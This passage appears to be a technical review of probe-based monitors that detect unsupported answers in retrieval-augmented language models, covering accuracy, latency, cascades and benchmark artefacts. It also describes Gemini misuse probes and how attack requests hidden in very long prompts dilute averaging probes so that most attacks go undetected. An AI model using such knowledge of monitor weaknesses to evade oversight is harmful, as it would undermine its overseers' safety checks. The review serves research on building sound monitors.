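In October 2026, Rathmayr and colleagues released the Grounding Probe, which uses an observer model with fixed weights. The observer processes the passages, question and finished answer as one text in a single pass, without generating anything. They tested the probe with four observers: Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B. The probe averages the hidden states of the answer's tokens at one middle layer into a vector h. It can ignore the hidden states of the passages and question because they are the same whatever the answer contains, since the answer comes last and each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens.

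The next step compresses h into a vector x of 512 numbers:

x = Wᵀ((h − μ)/s)

Here μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of each dimension over the training answers. Dividing by s puts all dimensions on the same scale, so the L2 penalty affects them equally. W projects the result onto the 512 directions along which the training answers vary most, regardless of their labels. Logistic regression then fits 512 weights and an offset to turn x into the probability that the answer is unsupported. Since standardising, projecting and weighting are all linear, the finished probe reduces to one weight for each dimension of h plus an offset.

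Rathmayr and colleagues fitted the probes to RAGTruth's 15,090 training responses, which took less than an hour per observer on one A100 graphics card. A probe works only with the observer, layer and input template it was fitted with. When the researchers accidentally ran an observer at a different numerical precision, AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16.

### Results on RAGTruth

The test set has 2,700 other responses, 450 from each of RAGTruth's six generators, and 34.9% of them are unsupported.

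| Detector | AUROC | F1 at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Qwen2.5 3B | 0.879 | 0.738 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 7B | 0.884 | 0.752 |
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.888 | 0.755 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 14B | 0.894 | 0.763 |
| LettuceDetect-large | 0.864 | 0.792 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 14B averaged with LettuceDetect-large | 0.924 | 0.820 |
| MiniCheck | 0.663 | 0.577 |

The largest observer has almost five times as many parameters as the smallest, but its AUROC is only 0.015 higher. LettuceDetect, which learned from the same human labels, comes close to the probes on AUROC and beats them on F1. *PARALLAX* (2026) reports very different results on RAGTruth, with AUROCs of 0.43 to 0.57 for every detector it tested there.

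The average weights LettuceDetect's highest token score at 0.45 and the probe's score at 0.55. Rathmayr and colleagues chose these weights using the test responses, which could inflate the result, but equal weights give almost the same AUROC (0.9236 instead of 0.9240). F1 falls more, from 0.820 to 0.804.

Averaging helps because the two detectors are good at different tasks. On summaries, the 14B probe reaches an AUROC of 0.838 and LettuceDetect reaches 0.746. On the business descriptions, LettuceDetect is slightly ahead, with 0.897 against the probe's 0.880. Summaries are still the weakest task for every observer, with AUROCs from 0.770 to 0.838, compared with 0.858 to 0.880 for the other two tasks.

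Rathmayr and colleagues also asked each observer directly whether any part of the response lacked support, and used the probability of "Yes" as the risk score. The AUROC was 0.661 to 0.728 for the Qwen models and 0.418 for Llama, which is worse than guessing. They conclude that the hidden state contains information that the model's verdict does not.

This comparison favours the probe, which was trained on 15,090 labelled responses. The verdicts came from a single untuned prompt, and the 3B model almost never answered "Yes". Probes trained on a different task, judging short answers without context, reached only 0.642 to 0.723 on the RAGTruth test, about the same as the prompted Qwen models. Part of that drop came from leaving out the projection to 512 dimensions. Much of the probe's advantage may therefore come from learning what RAGTruth's annotators count as unsupported, including rules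 that a model could hardly guess, such as the one about empty fields in business records. A fairer test would train the observer on the same labels to give better verdicts.

### Pooling, layer and capacity

To find out which hidden states to use, Rathmayr and colleagues compared several options by cross-validation on 5,000 training responses. The figures are comparable with one another but not with the test results:

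| Hidden states | AUROC across the four observers |
|---|---|
| Average over the answer, middle layer | 0.733–0.803 |
| Average over the answer, last layer | 0.668–0.736 |
| Second-last token of the answer, best layer | 0.632–0.703 |
| Last token before the answer, best layer | 0.522–0.524 |

Averaging over the answer's tokens worked better than using a single token at every layer tested. A single token can miss an error elsewhere in the answer. Averaging dilutes a short error, but the probe can evidently learn to recognise small shifts. For example, if five tokens in a 100-token answer shift by 2 units along some direction, the average shifts by only 0.1.

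The result for the last token before the answer is suspiciously low. Although that token can't carry information about the answer, it should identify the task, and the share of unsupported responses in the test set ranges from 17.8% to 64.3% depending on the task. Ranking the test responses by task alone would give an AUROC of about 0.73. The result may be low because most of the 5,000 responses came from one task. If so, the evidence for the advice on pooling and layers comes only from that task.

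The probe's capacity, or how freely it can fit its training data, matters as much as the choice of hidden states. With all 5,120 dimensions of the 14B observer and the default penalty, the probe ranked its training responses almost perfectly (0.9995) but reached only 0.801 on the test set. Projecting to 512 dimensions raised the test result to 0.894. Tuning the penalty on the full hidden state worked slightly better, giving 0.886 to 0.900 across the four observers, compared with 0.879 to 0.894 with the projection. The projection is therefore a convenience that avoids searching for the right penalty.

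Without either remedy, the 3B observer had the highest test AUROC (0.851), while the larger observers scored between 0.786 and 0.810. Controlling capacity poorly can make a smaller model look like the better observer.

### Length, task and closed models

A probe can also rank answers by properties that accompany errors, such as length. Longer responses have more room for mistakes, and length alone gives an AUROC of 0.664. Rathmayr and colleagues controlled for this by comparing responses within ten groups of similar length. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.894 to 0.881, so length explains little of the result.

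Differences between tasks and generators explain more. The 14B probe's AUROC averages 0.859 when computed separately for each of the three tasks, and 0.857 when computed separately for each of the six generators. Neither average holds both task and generator constant. For example, GPT-4's responses still mix business descriptions, where errors are common, with questions, where they are rarer. The AUROC for one generator on one task could be even lower.

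The results for closed models are lower than the overall figure but still useful. The probe scores 0.811 on GPT-4's responses and 0.824 on GPT-3.5's, and averaging its scores with LettuceDetect's raises these to 0.872 and 0.858. These results are uncertain because the closed models made few errors. Only 42 of GPT-4's 450 responses are unsupported, and the 95% interval for its averaged result runs from 0.807 to 0.930.

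An earlier detector reached similar figures with a more complicated method. In *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) ran answers through seven models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters and computed eighteen kinds of measurement. The most important was how much each attention head attends to the source. On their own split of RAGTruth, their AUROC was 0.81 to 0.84 overall, and 0.849 on GPT-4's responses with the two best models. One of the eighteen measurements is the output of Vectara's text-based detector, so the result does not come from internal states alone. On LLM-AggreFact, which they kept out of training, their balanced accuracy was 67% to 70%, compared with 75% for a version of MiniCheck. Singh and colleagues attribute the gap to longer source documents, because they had cut the training documents to 1,200 characters.

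A probe for closed models must also work on generators that were absent from its training data. Rathmayr and colleagues tested this by leaving out one generator at a time. With the amount of training data held constant, this changed the average AUROC by only 0.002 to 0.004. But RAGTruth has answers from all six generators for every input, so the training data still contained the test prompts, paired with other models' answers. When the researchers removed those prompts too, the average change was −0.003, and the changes for individual generators ranged from −0.018 to +0.013. They estimate that a missing generator could lower AUROC by about 0.02. All six models date from 2023, however, and three are sizes of Llama 2, so the test can't show how the probe would handle the subtler errors of a 2026 model.

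Newer models may also make errors less often, which would lower a detector's precision even if it ranked answers equally well. On the two generators with unsupported rates near 10%, the probe's F1 was only 0.404 to 0.405. Suppose a detector catches 60% of unsupported answers and wrongly flags 15% of faithful ones. Its F1 is 0.69 if half of the answers are unsupported, but 0.41 if a tenth are, because most of the answers it flags are then faithful.

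The probes transferred unevenly to HaluEval without retraining. AUROC was 0.837 to 0.943 for question answering, 0.682 to 0.804 for dialogue and 0.643 to 0.704 for summaries. RAGTruth has no dialogue, which may explain the lower dialogue scores. It does include summaries, so having the same task in both datasets doesn't guarantee transfer.

### A Single Direction of Truth

In *A Single Direction of Truth*, a workshop paper at the ICML machine-learning conference, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) probed an "observer", a model that had not generated the response. Their observers were mostly Gemma-2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. A linear probe read the observer's hidden state at the final token of the text, usually a full stop, and classified the last sentence as supported or not. Rathmayr and colleagues, writing a year later, say they know of no earlier work that probes a model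 that did not generate the response.

A GPT-4.1 model replaced one sentence in a news summary with either a faithful sentence or one containing an invented detail. On two news collections, the probe reached F1 scores of 0.97 and 0.99. On ContraTales, a set of short stories whose last sentence may contradict an earlier one (for example, a character described as bald goes for a haircut), it reached 0.75 with the 9-billion-parameter observer and 0.84 with the largest observer.

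A probe trained on one news collection lost little accuracy on the other. This is limited evidence of a general signal, because the same procedure created the errors in both. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of answers based on documents, found that probes trained on manually edited errors transferred poorly to errors that models made themselves. O'Neill and colleagues name their reliance on model-written errors as the main limitation.

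They also steered a model. They took the probe's direction in Gemma-2-2B, scaled it by up to 60 in either direction, and added it to the hidden state once, as the same model began to summarise a news article. With 128 summaries at each strength, and GPT-4.1 as judge, the two extremes gave:

| Strength | Summaries with hallucinations | Repetition rate |
|---|---|---|
| +60 | 86% | Below 5% |
| −60 | 35% | 84% |

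The direction affects what the model writes, but pushing against hallucination mostly produced repetitive text. Repeating a phrase adds no new claims, so repetition could explain much of the drop in hallucination. When O'Neill and colleagues applied a probe on the 9-billion-parameter model to a million stretches of ordinary text, the lowest-scoring passages also consistently contained repetition. The direction may therefore partly separate new content from repeated content, which would help a detector but would be a poor way to correct answers. The steering experiment also used a direction from the generator, so it doesn't show that a direction found in an observer could steer another model.

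In a last experiment, they continued training the observers on 1,000 correct endings from ContraTales and then refitted the probe. F1 with the 9-billion-parameter model rose from 0.75 to 0.89. ContraTales has 2,000 examples. If half are correct, the observer had trained on every correct ending in the test data, which alone could explain the gain.

### Whether the generator's own states contain more

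Observer probes suggest that any capable model that processes a passage and then an answer may represent the mismatch between them. The generator also processes both, so when a detector that uses its hidden states reaches an AUROC of 0.88 on RAGTruth, this needn't mean that the generator knew its answer was unsupported.

A generator's hidden states depend only on its weights and the text so far, so running the finished answer through the same model with the same prompt reproduces them, apart from rounding. An observer therefore differs from the generator only in its weights, which include the facts it memorised in training. For example, if the generator fills a gap in the passages with a fact it memorised only weakly, its hidden states might reflect that weakness, while those of an observer that memorised different facts would show nothing unusual.

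Results from separate studies can't show how much this matters. On Llama-2-13B's responses, the Grounding Probe reaches 0.916, while ReDeEP and LUMINA, which use that model's own states, reach 0.82 and 0.857. (Rathmayr and colleagues attribute the 0.857 to GPT-4 and ChatGPT responses, but LUMINA's results list it for Llama-2-13B.) The Grounding Probe's advantage could come entirely from its thousands of labelled examples, since ReDeEP and LUMINA rely mainly on fixed formulas. Rathmayr and colleagues did not train their probe on any generator's own states.

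A matched comparison would use the same answers, evidence, labels and type of probe for both models, and tune the probe's capacity separately for each. Each model should also read the other's answers, because one may be a better reader in general. Suppose model A reaches an AUROC of 0.88 on its own answers and model B reaches 0.84 on them, while both reach 0.90 on B's answers. A leads by 0.04 on its own answers, and B has no lead on its own. The average of the two leads, 0.02, estimates the advantage a model gets from reading its own answers, because averaging cancels any general difference between the two readers.

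Two studies come close to this design, but both tested whether answers were true. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), five models each read long answers written by all five to find invented names, dates and citations. Detectors reading another model's answers were typically within 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC of those reading their own, and detectors built on larger models did better regardless of which model wrote the text. Obeso and colleagues conclude that the detectors mostly use features not specific to one model.

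In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used hidden states from the question alone to predict whether a model would answer correctly. Over full test sets, a model's own states had no reliable advantage over another model's. On questions that one model got right and the other wrong, a model's own states had an advantage of 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC, averaged over layers, for two collections of factual questions, but no advantage in mathematics. This is evidence that a model's states contain some private information about what it remembers. But the selected questions exaggerate the practical value of this information, because the two models always have opposite results on them, so any sign of the other model's own success favors the wrong prediction. The researchers gave the models no passages. When both models have the passages, this private information may matter less, except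 perhaps for answers that draw on memory.

Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) ran the closest test for answers based on documents in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, published in October. They tried to find the exact token at which an unsupported passage begins. For Mistral-7B's answers to RAGTruth questions, they compared Mistral's own states with those of SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, where guessing scores 0.005 because so few tokens begin an unsupported passage. Three of the five classifiers include a conditional random field (CRF), which scores whole sequences of labels and learns, for example, that an unsupported passage can't continue before it has begun.

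| Classifier | Mistral's own states | SmolLM2's states |
|---|---|---|
| Each token separately | 0.172 | 0.130 |
| Recurrent network | 0.205 | 0.193 |
| Recurrent network with CRF | 0.172 | 0.227 |
| Recurrent network with attention and CRF | 0.221 | 0.242 |
| BERT with CRF | 0.043 | 0.079 |

The design is matched in one direction, with the same test answers and classifiers for both models, and it rules out the explanation that the observer did better because it was larger. But the test set contains only 57 of these starting tokens, the researchers trained each classifier once, and SmolLM2 does better only when the classifier includes a CRF. A few tokens could reverse most of the differences. Gupta and Buscaldi call the result preliminary for these reasons.

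Overfitting could also have affected the comparison. Classifiers on Mistral's hidden states had more opportunity to overfit, because those states have more dimensions than SmolLM2's and the training data contained few starting tokens. Overfitting also appears to be why Rathmayr and colleagues' smallest observer performed best. The choice of layers may also have disadvantaged either model. In a later check on SmolLM2's own answers, ten randomly chosen layers matched or outperformed the ten selected by the method on precision, recall and F1.

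The study therefore makes the right kind of comparison, but with too little data to settle the question. RAGTruth could support a larger comparison because four of its six generators have public weights. Researchers could run each of these four models on the answers from all four and fit the same probe each time. They could then add the generator's states to an observer's and measure whether AUROC rises, which would show directly whether the generator's states contain information that the observer's lack.

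## What the check costs while a user waits

The generator computes its hidden states anyway, so a monitor that uses them adds very little work. An observer has to process the passages and the answer a second time, and a large judge model often runs on another company's servers. But the longest delay can come from scoring only complete answers, because the system then can't show the user any checked text until the generator has finished writing.

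### From hidden states to a score

A monitor that reads the generator's own states has to copy them out of the running model, move them to the processor that computes the score, encode the evidence if the formula needs it, and do the arithmetic. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, timed the copying step for one layer of Qwen2.5-7B. Copying caused no measurable delay when the model handled one request at a time, and a 0.067% delay when it handled eight. One forward pass for a single request took about 26 ms. Gao doesn't name the graphics card, and the figures exclude the time taken to run the probe.

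The copied data took up 4 to 41 MiB, depending on the length of the text, or roughly 600 to 6,000 tokens at two bytes per number. A 25 GB/s connection would take 1.7 ms to move 41 MiB, more than twice the time that Yu and colleagues report for all of LatentAudit. Averaging the hidden states on the graphics card first avoids this delay, because it leaves only one vector of about 7 KB to copy.

LatentAudit's reported time is 0.77 ms. Yu and colleagues don't name the hardware or say whether this includes encoding the evidence. They once call the figure "end-to-end", which suggests that it does. But they also list INSIDE at 3.8 ms, and the original version of INSIDE needs several extra answers that would take seconds to generate. Unless they used a version without the extra answers, some of these figures cover only the final calculation. This uncertainty matters little to a user, because the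 system has the passages before the generator starts and can encode them while the generator writes.

Each check needs little arithmetic. Rathmayr and colleagues report that a linear probe takes under 0.5 ms. LatentAudit multiplies a vector of 4,096 numbers by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which takes about 17 million multiplications, compared with the roughly 8 billion that an 8-billion-parameter model needs to produce one token.

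Fixed overhead, such as starting a calculation on the graphics card, seems to take more time than the arithmetic at this scale. Yu and colleagues report 1.5 ms for SAPLMA, which they describe as a linear probe, although it needs far fewer multiplications than LatentAudit. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that its simplest probe took 1.66 ms for one answer, but 0.15 ms per answer when it processed many together.

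Salehmohamed and colleagues, who ran their experiments on an A100, also timed probes together with generation. Llama-2-7B took 4.33 seconds on average to answer a question about a supplied passage, and five probes of different sizes added between 1.3 and 6.7 ms, or 0.03% to 0.15%. The generation time already includes saving the hidden states of all 32 layers, and they don't report the time without saving them, so we can't tell from this test whether saving them adds time.

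The slower probes were also more accurate. With labels from a Mistral-7B judge, AUROC on 5,000 test answers rose from 0.74 for the simplest probe to 0.86 for a small transformer that took 3.6 ms. Saving two milliseconds is therefore a poor reason to choose a less accurate probe, at least if it runs only once per answer.

### Memory and storage

Salehmohamed and colleagues store 4,096 two-byte numbers for each token at each of 32 layers. Even with answers cut off at 96 tokens, this takes 24 MiB per answer, or about 380 GB for their 15,000 answers. A service that kept this much for a million answers would need 25 TB, or about 8 GB if it kept only one averaged vector per answer.

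LatentAudit uses eight tokens from one layer, or 64 KiB per answer. It also needs the inverse covariance matrix, which takes up 64 MiB at four bytes per number, but all requests can share one copy.

An observer needs much more memory because its weights have to stay loaded. At two bytes per parameter, a 3-billion-parameter observer takes up about 6 GB and a 14-billion-parameter one about 28 GB, or 70% of the memory on the 40 GB A100 that Rathmayr and colleagues used. The fitted probe adds only 4 to 11 MB.

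### A worked example

Suppose an answer has 200 tokens and each takes 26 ms, the time that Gao measured for one forward pass. (Gao doesn't state that this was the time to generate a token, so using it that way is an assumption.) The generator then needs 5.2 seconds. A check that starts after the last token adds:

| Check | Added time | Increase in the wait | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, arithmetic only | Under 0.5 ms | Under 0.01% | A100 |
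| LatentAudit | 0.77 ms | 0.015% | Not stated |
| Observer with 3 billion parameters | 60 ms | 1.2% | A100 |
| Observer with 14 billion parameters | 198 ms | 3.8% | A100 |
| GPT-4o judge | About 5,300 ms | 102% | Remote service |

These figures come from different machines and different texts, so only the large differences are meaningful. The judge's time also isn't typical of all judges. GPT-4o had to return only one word, so most of the 5.3 seconds probably went to the network and the remote service. When Rathmayr and colleagues ran their smallest observer on a rented A100, it returned a verdict in 41 ms, although it was much less accurate than the probe.

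The time an observer takes also depends on the length of the text. On RAGTruth's test responses, the smallest observer took 60 ms and the text classifier LettuceDetect-large took 81 ms. When Rathmayr and colleagues included shorter texts from HaluEval, LettuceDetect was faster, averaging 37 ms to the observer's 49 ms. The longest RAGTruth input filled about two-thirds of a 4,096-token limit, so the measurements don't cover very long documents.

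Their most accurate detector averages the scores of the largest observer and LettuceDetect. Running both at once would ideally take only as long as the slower one. On two A100s in the same machine, it took 1.33 times as long, which would raise the observer's 198 ms to about 263 ms. Running them one after the other takes 279 ms, so a second graphics card would save only about 16 ms.

A better way to save time might be to let the observer process the passages while the generator is still writing. The passages' hidden states don't depend on the answer, so the observer would only have the answer's tokens left to process at the end. Rathmayr and colleagues timed the full pass without this overlap.

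### Complete answers and streamed answers

The percentages in the example assume that the user waits for the complete answer anyway. Many chat systems instead stream the answer, showing each word as soon as the generator produces it. With streaming, the first word in the example could appear within a fraction of a second.

A score pooled over the whole answer can't be computed until the model has generated the last token. If the system holds the answer back until then, the user sees nothing for 5.2 seconds, even if the monitor takes no time. It could instead stream the answer and add a warning at the end, but by then a nurse may already have read the wrong dose. LatentAudit has this limitation because it chooses its eight tokens from the complete text. The Grounding Probe has it too, at least in the form that Rathmayr and colleagues tested.

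A compromise is to release one sentence at a time. A 25-token sentence takes 0.65 seconds to write at 26 ms per token, so the first checked text could appear after that plus the time for the check. The monitor would then have to work on single sentences, as O'Neill and colleagues' probe already does. But a threshold fitted to averages over whole answers may be wrong for averages over 25 tokens.

### Scoring each token

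Token-level probes, such as the detectors of Obeso and colleagues, can react even earlier. Salehmohamed and colleagues argue that hidden states suit early warnings because the model computes the state that predicts a token before the system displays it. A probe could therefore raise an alarm before the user sees the error.

The hidden state that predicts a token doesn't determine which token the model will sample. Suppose the model gives 1889 a probability of 0.7 and 1925 a probability of 0.3 as the year the Eiffel Tower opened. The hidden state is the same whichever year the model samples, so a probe on it gives the right and wrong answers the same score. To tell them apart, the probe needs the state that the model computes after processing the chosen year. The model computes that state anyway to predict the next token, so delaying the text by one token (26 ms in the example) is enough.

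Salehmohamed and colleagues run their probes on the finished answer, and they acknowledge that they didn't test how early a signal becomes reliable. Whether a claim is an error may also become clear only later in the sentence. "The drug reduced mortality" might be unsupported on its own but supported once the model adds "in patients under 60".

Running a probe after every token also multiplies the delay it adds. At 0.5 ms per token, a linear probe adds 0.1 seconds to a 200-token answer, or 2%. Salehmohamed and colleagues' slowest probe, at 6.7 ms per token, would add 1.3 seconds, or 26%, unless it ran while the generator was computing the next token.

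### Probes in Gemini

The most detailed evidence from a production setting concerns misuse rather than faithfulness. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that researchers at Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google used the findings when it deployed misuse probes in public versions of Gemini.

These probes use a middle layer's hidden states for the user's prompt, which the model computes before it writes anything, so they can finish before the first word of the answer. A faithfulness check can't finish that early because it needs an answer to check.

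The main technical problem was the length of prompts. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on attack requests placed in very long prompts full of computer code. The harmless long prompts in the test averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The results for long prompts were:

| Detector | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
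| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Rolling attention probe | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 6.1% | 0.7% |

An average over 900,000 tokens hardly changes when a few of them contain an attack. An attention probe tries to solve this by learning which tokens deserve more weight. If token j has a relevance sⱼ and a value vⱼ, each of the probe's heads computes

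score = Σⱼ e^(sⱼ) vⱼ / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)

and the probe adds up the heads. But a token with 1,000 times the normal weight still gets only 0.1% of the total weight among a million tokens.

MultiMax replaces the weighted average in each head with the single highest value, which other tokens can't dilute. But with more tokens, a high value is more likely to occur by accident, which probably explains the false alarms. As a compromise, the rolling attention probe computes a weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest result.

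Training on long prompts fixed the ordinary attention probe, but cost 22 times as much because the hidden states no longer fit in the accelerators' memory. A better design achieved a similar result without the extra cost.

The same problem could affect faithfulness monitors on answers much longer than RAGTruth's. None of these studies tested MultiMax or rolling windows on unsupported answers.

These designs also suit streaming, because updating the score for each new token takes little computation. Kramár and colleagues show that an attention probe needn't return to earlier tokens. Each head can keep two running totals, the weighted sum of the values and the sum of the weights, and divide the first by the second. For example, three tokens with weights of 1, 1 and 2 and values of 0, 0 and 4 give totals of 8 and 4, so the score is 2. A fourth token with a weight of 1 and a value of 0 changes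 the totals to 8 and 5, and the score falls to 1.6. MultiMax needs only the highest value so far, which stays at 4. But Kramár and colleagues tested only prompts, and leave the monitoring of partly written answers to later research.

### Sending uncertain cases to a larger model

Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with a judge in a cascade. The rolling attention probe scores every prompt. The system accepts prompts that score below a lower threshold, flags those that score above an upper threshold, and sends only the rest to the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

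To choose the thresholds, they start by sending every prompt to Flash. They then move prompts at the two ends of the score range to the probe, beginning where this adds the least error for each Flash call avoided. Sometimes the error falls, because the probe is right about prompts that Flash gets wrong, so a cascade of the two can be more accurate than either alone.

The researchers measured error with a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. Flash alone had an error of 2.04%, and the rolling attention probe 2.64%. They write that a variant of this probe outperformed all the language models, but they report an error of 2.50% for it, which is higher than Flash's. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model. The cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, but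 the error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

It is unclear how often this cascade used Flash. Kramár and colleagues give 8% in one place and about 3% in another for what appears to be the same setting. If every call cost the same, a fiftieth of the cost would correspond to 2% of prompts, so 8% would fit only if those prompts were much shorter than average.

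A cascade makes most waits short and a few long. Suppose a faithfulness monitor sends 8% of answers to a judge that takes 5.3 seconds. The judge adds an average of 0.42 seconds per answer, but 92% of users wait only for the probe.

A cascade can also reduce accuracy. Rathmayr and colleagues ran LettuceDetect first and replaced its score with the probe's only when LettuceDetect was uncertain. Compared with LettuceDetect alone, AUROC rose by 0.019 to 0.029, but F1 at the best threshold fell by 0.026 to 0.042. The two detectors' scores have different distributions, so no single threshold worked well for the mixture. Averaging both scores for every answer worked better. The Gemini cascade avoids this problem because Flash returns a final verdict instead of another score. For faithfulness, such a cascade would need a judge that is more reliable than the probe on the uncertain answers.

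## Testing whether the score measures faithfulness

A detector that flags long answers instead of unsupported ones is not useful, even if it adds only a millisecond of latency. In most test collections, unsupported answers differ from faithful ones in several ways at once, and a detector can get a high AUROC from any of these differences. To find out which one it uses, experiments must hold the others constant.

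### High scores for the wrong reason

Length is the simplest of these differences. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answer questions from three datasets without supporting documents. Wrong answers tended to be longer. Counting the tokens in one answer gave an average AUROC of 0.67 for Llama and 0.69 for Mistral, compared with 0.75 and 0.69 for INSIDE's EigenScore. The EigenScore also correlated with length at 0.83 to 0.89, so much of its success may come from length. Other detectors depend less on length. The Grounding Probe, for example, lost only 0.013 AUROC when Rathmayr and colleagues compared answers of similar length.

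Poor labels can reward the same shortcut. Many studies label answers by ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. Extra detail lowers the score even if it is correct, and Janiak and colleagues found that answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the usual cut-off. A detector that responds to length will agree with such labels. When a GPT-4o-mini judge supplied the labels instead, the EigenScore's average AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.69 with Llama and from 0.82 to 0.66 with Mistral. (The abstract reports drops of up to 45.9%, but this figure divides by the lower AUROC. The score in question fell from 0.852 to 0.584, or by 31%.)

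Constructed negatives can add differences in topic and style. LatentAudit's tests swapped the evidence, and a new passage may differ in subject as well as in what it supports. Style can differ when the right and wrong answers come from different sources. In the question-answering part of *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT wrote the wrong answers, while the right ones came from HotpotQA. HotpotQA's answers are usually a name or a short phrase, but one of the wrong answers is the full sentence "750 7th Avenue and 101 Park Avenue are located in Albany, New York." A detector could learn to classify full sentences as wrong without using the evidence.

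Another problem is teacher forcing, in which researchers paste a ready-made answer after the question and record the model's hidden states as if the model had written it. Suppose a passage gives 1889 as the Eiffel Tower's opening year and a researcher pastes in "1925", to which the model had assigned a probability of 0.001. The hidden states may reflect how improbable the pasted word was. When a model writes "1925" itself, it has usually given the word a much higher probability, perhaps 0.3. A detector that learned to recognise improbable text would therefore catch the pasted error but might miss the one the model wrote.

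Teacher forcing doesn't always mislead. The Grounding Probe's observers read RAGTruth answers that other models wrote, but this is true of both the faithful and the unsupported answers, and a deployed observer would also read another model's text. Teacher forcing becomes a problem when the errors in the supplied answers differ from those that occur when the monitor is in use. This may be why the direction that Lee and colleagues computed from ready-made TruthfulQA answers did no better than guessing on answers the model wrote itself.

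### The PARALLAX re-examination

In May 2026, Hussain and Kantarcioglu released *PARALLAX*, which tests 22 detection methods on Llama-3.3-70B and a few of them on eleven other models. The methods include established detectors and several new ones, such as DRIFT, a logistic regression on the differences between a model's hidden states at several upper layers. The six test collections are HaluEval, MedHallu (medical questions), TruthfulQA, a legal collection, RAGTruth and HaluBench.

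Hussain and Kantarcioglu argue that the first four collections place a ready-made answer in the model's input. To measure how much this helps, they built a baseline that compares text embeddings and has no access to the model's hidden states. They flag a detector's result as a possible artefact if it beats this baseline by less than 0.05. Some of the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B were:

| Detector | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
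|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.89 | – | 0.77 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| INSIDE | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Average log-probability | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| DRIFT variant using log-probabilities | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.76 |

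On HaluEval, the text baseline did slightly better than DRIFT. Hussain and Kantarcioglu then had the model write its own answers to the HaluEval questions, and DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. This is strong evidence that a high score on HaluEval's ready-made answers is a poor guide to performance on answers the model generates. It doesn't show how much of the drop comes from teacher forcing, because the model's own mistakes also differ in kind and style from those ChatGPT wrote for HaluEval.

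The average log-probability of an answer's tokens was nearly useless on every collection. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that models give high probability to wrong words. But the DRIFT variant that uses log-probabilities reached 0.87 on HaluEval and MedHallu, though only 0.52 on RAGTruth. An average over many tokens can stay high even when one word is improbable, so a fair baseline should also include the lowest token log-probability in the answer.

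The paper's conclusions about the other collections are less secure. Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024), in *Lynx*, built HaluBench mostly from ready-made answers, but Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat it as a collection of live ones, and DRIFT's 0.91 there as genuine detection. About 10,000 of HaluBench's 15,000 rows come from HaluEval, 4,000 from four collections in which GPT-4o edited correct answers to make the wrong ones, and 900 from RAGTruth. Unless Hussain and Kantarcioglu replaced and relabelled these answers, HaluBench has much the same weakness as HaluEval.

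Hussain and Kantarcioglu call an AUROC of 0.57 the ceiling for RAGTruth, far below the Grounding Probe's 0.88 to 0.89. Their own results contradict this ceiling, because a method that measures the variance of activations scored 0.78. Two differences in design could explain why the trained probes scored so low. First, DRIFT had 49,164 input features and only 400 RAGTruth training examples, whereas Rathmayr and colleagues had 15,090 examples and still needed to limit their probe's capacity. Second, the trained probes may not have read the labelled answers, since Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that internal states carry little signal "when no answer text is present to exploit". If so, their result is close to what Rathmayr and colleagues found for the last token before the answer (0.52), and it doesn't apply to a monitor that reads the answer.

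Several figures also conflict. DRIFT's AUROC on MedHallu is 0.55 in the main results and 0.89 in a later check. Two reported gaps between a detector and the text baseline imply a baseline AUROC above 1, which is impossible. The HaluEval finding is the most reliable because the results from the text baseline and the live answers both support it.

### Confident errors in financial answers

A monitor may also measure only the model's visible confidence, which is simpler to get from token probabilities. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, July 2026) tested whether hidden states add any information beyond that confidence. Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each answered about 6,100 questions from FinQA and 1,138 from TAT-QA. Each question came with an excerpt from a company filing, and the model had to find one to three numbers in it and calculate a result, such as a growth rate. A program marked the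 answer correct if it was within 2% of the reference, allowing for differences in units.

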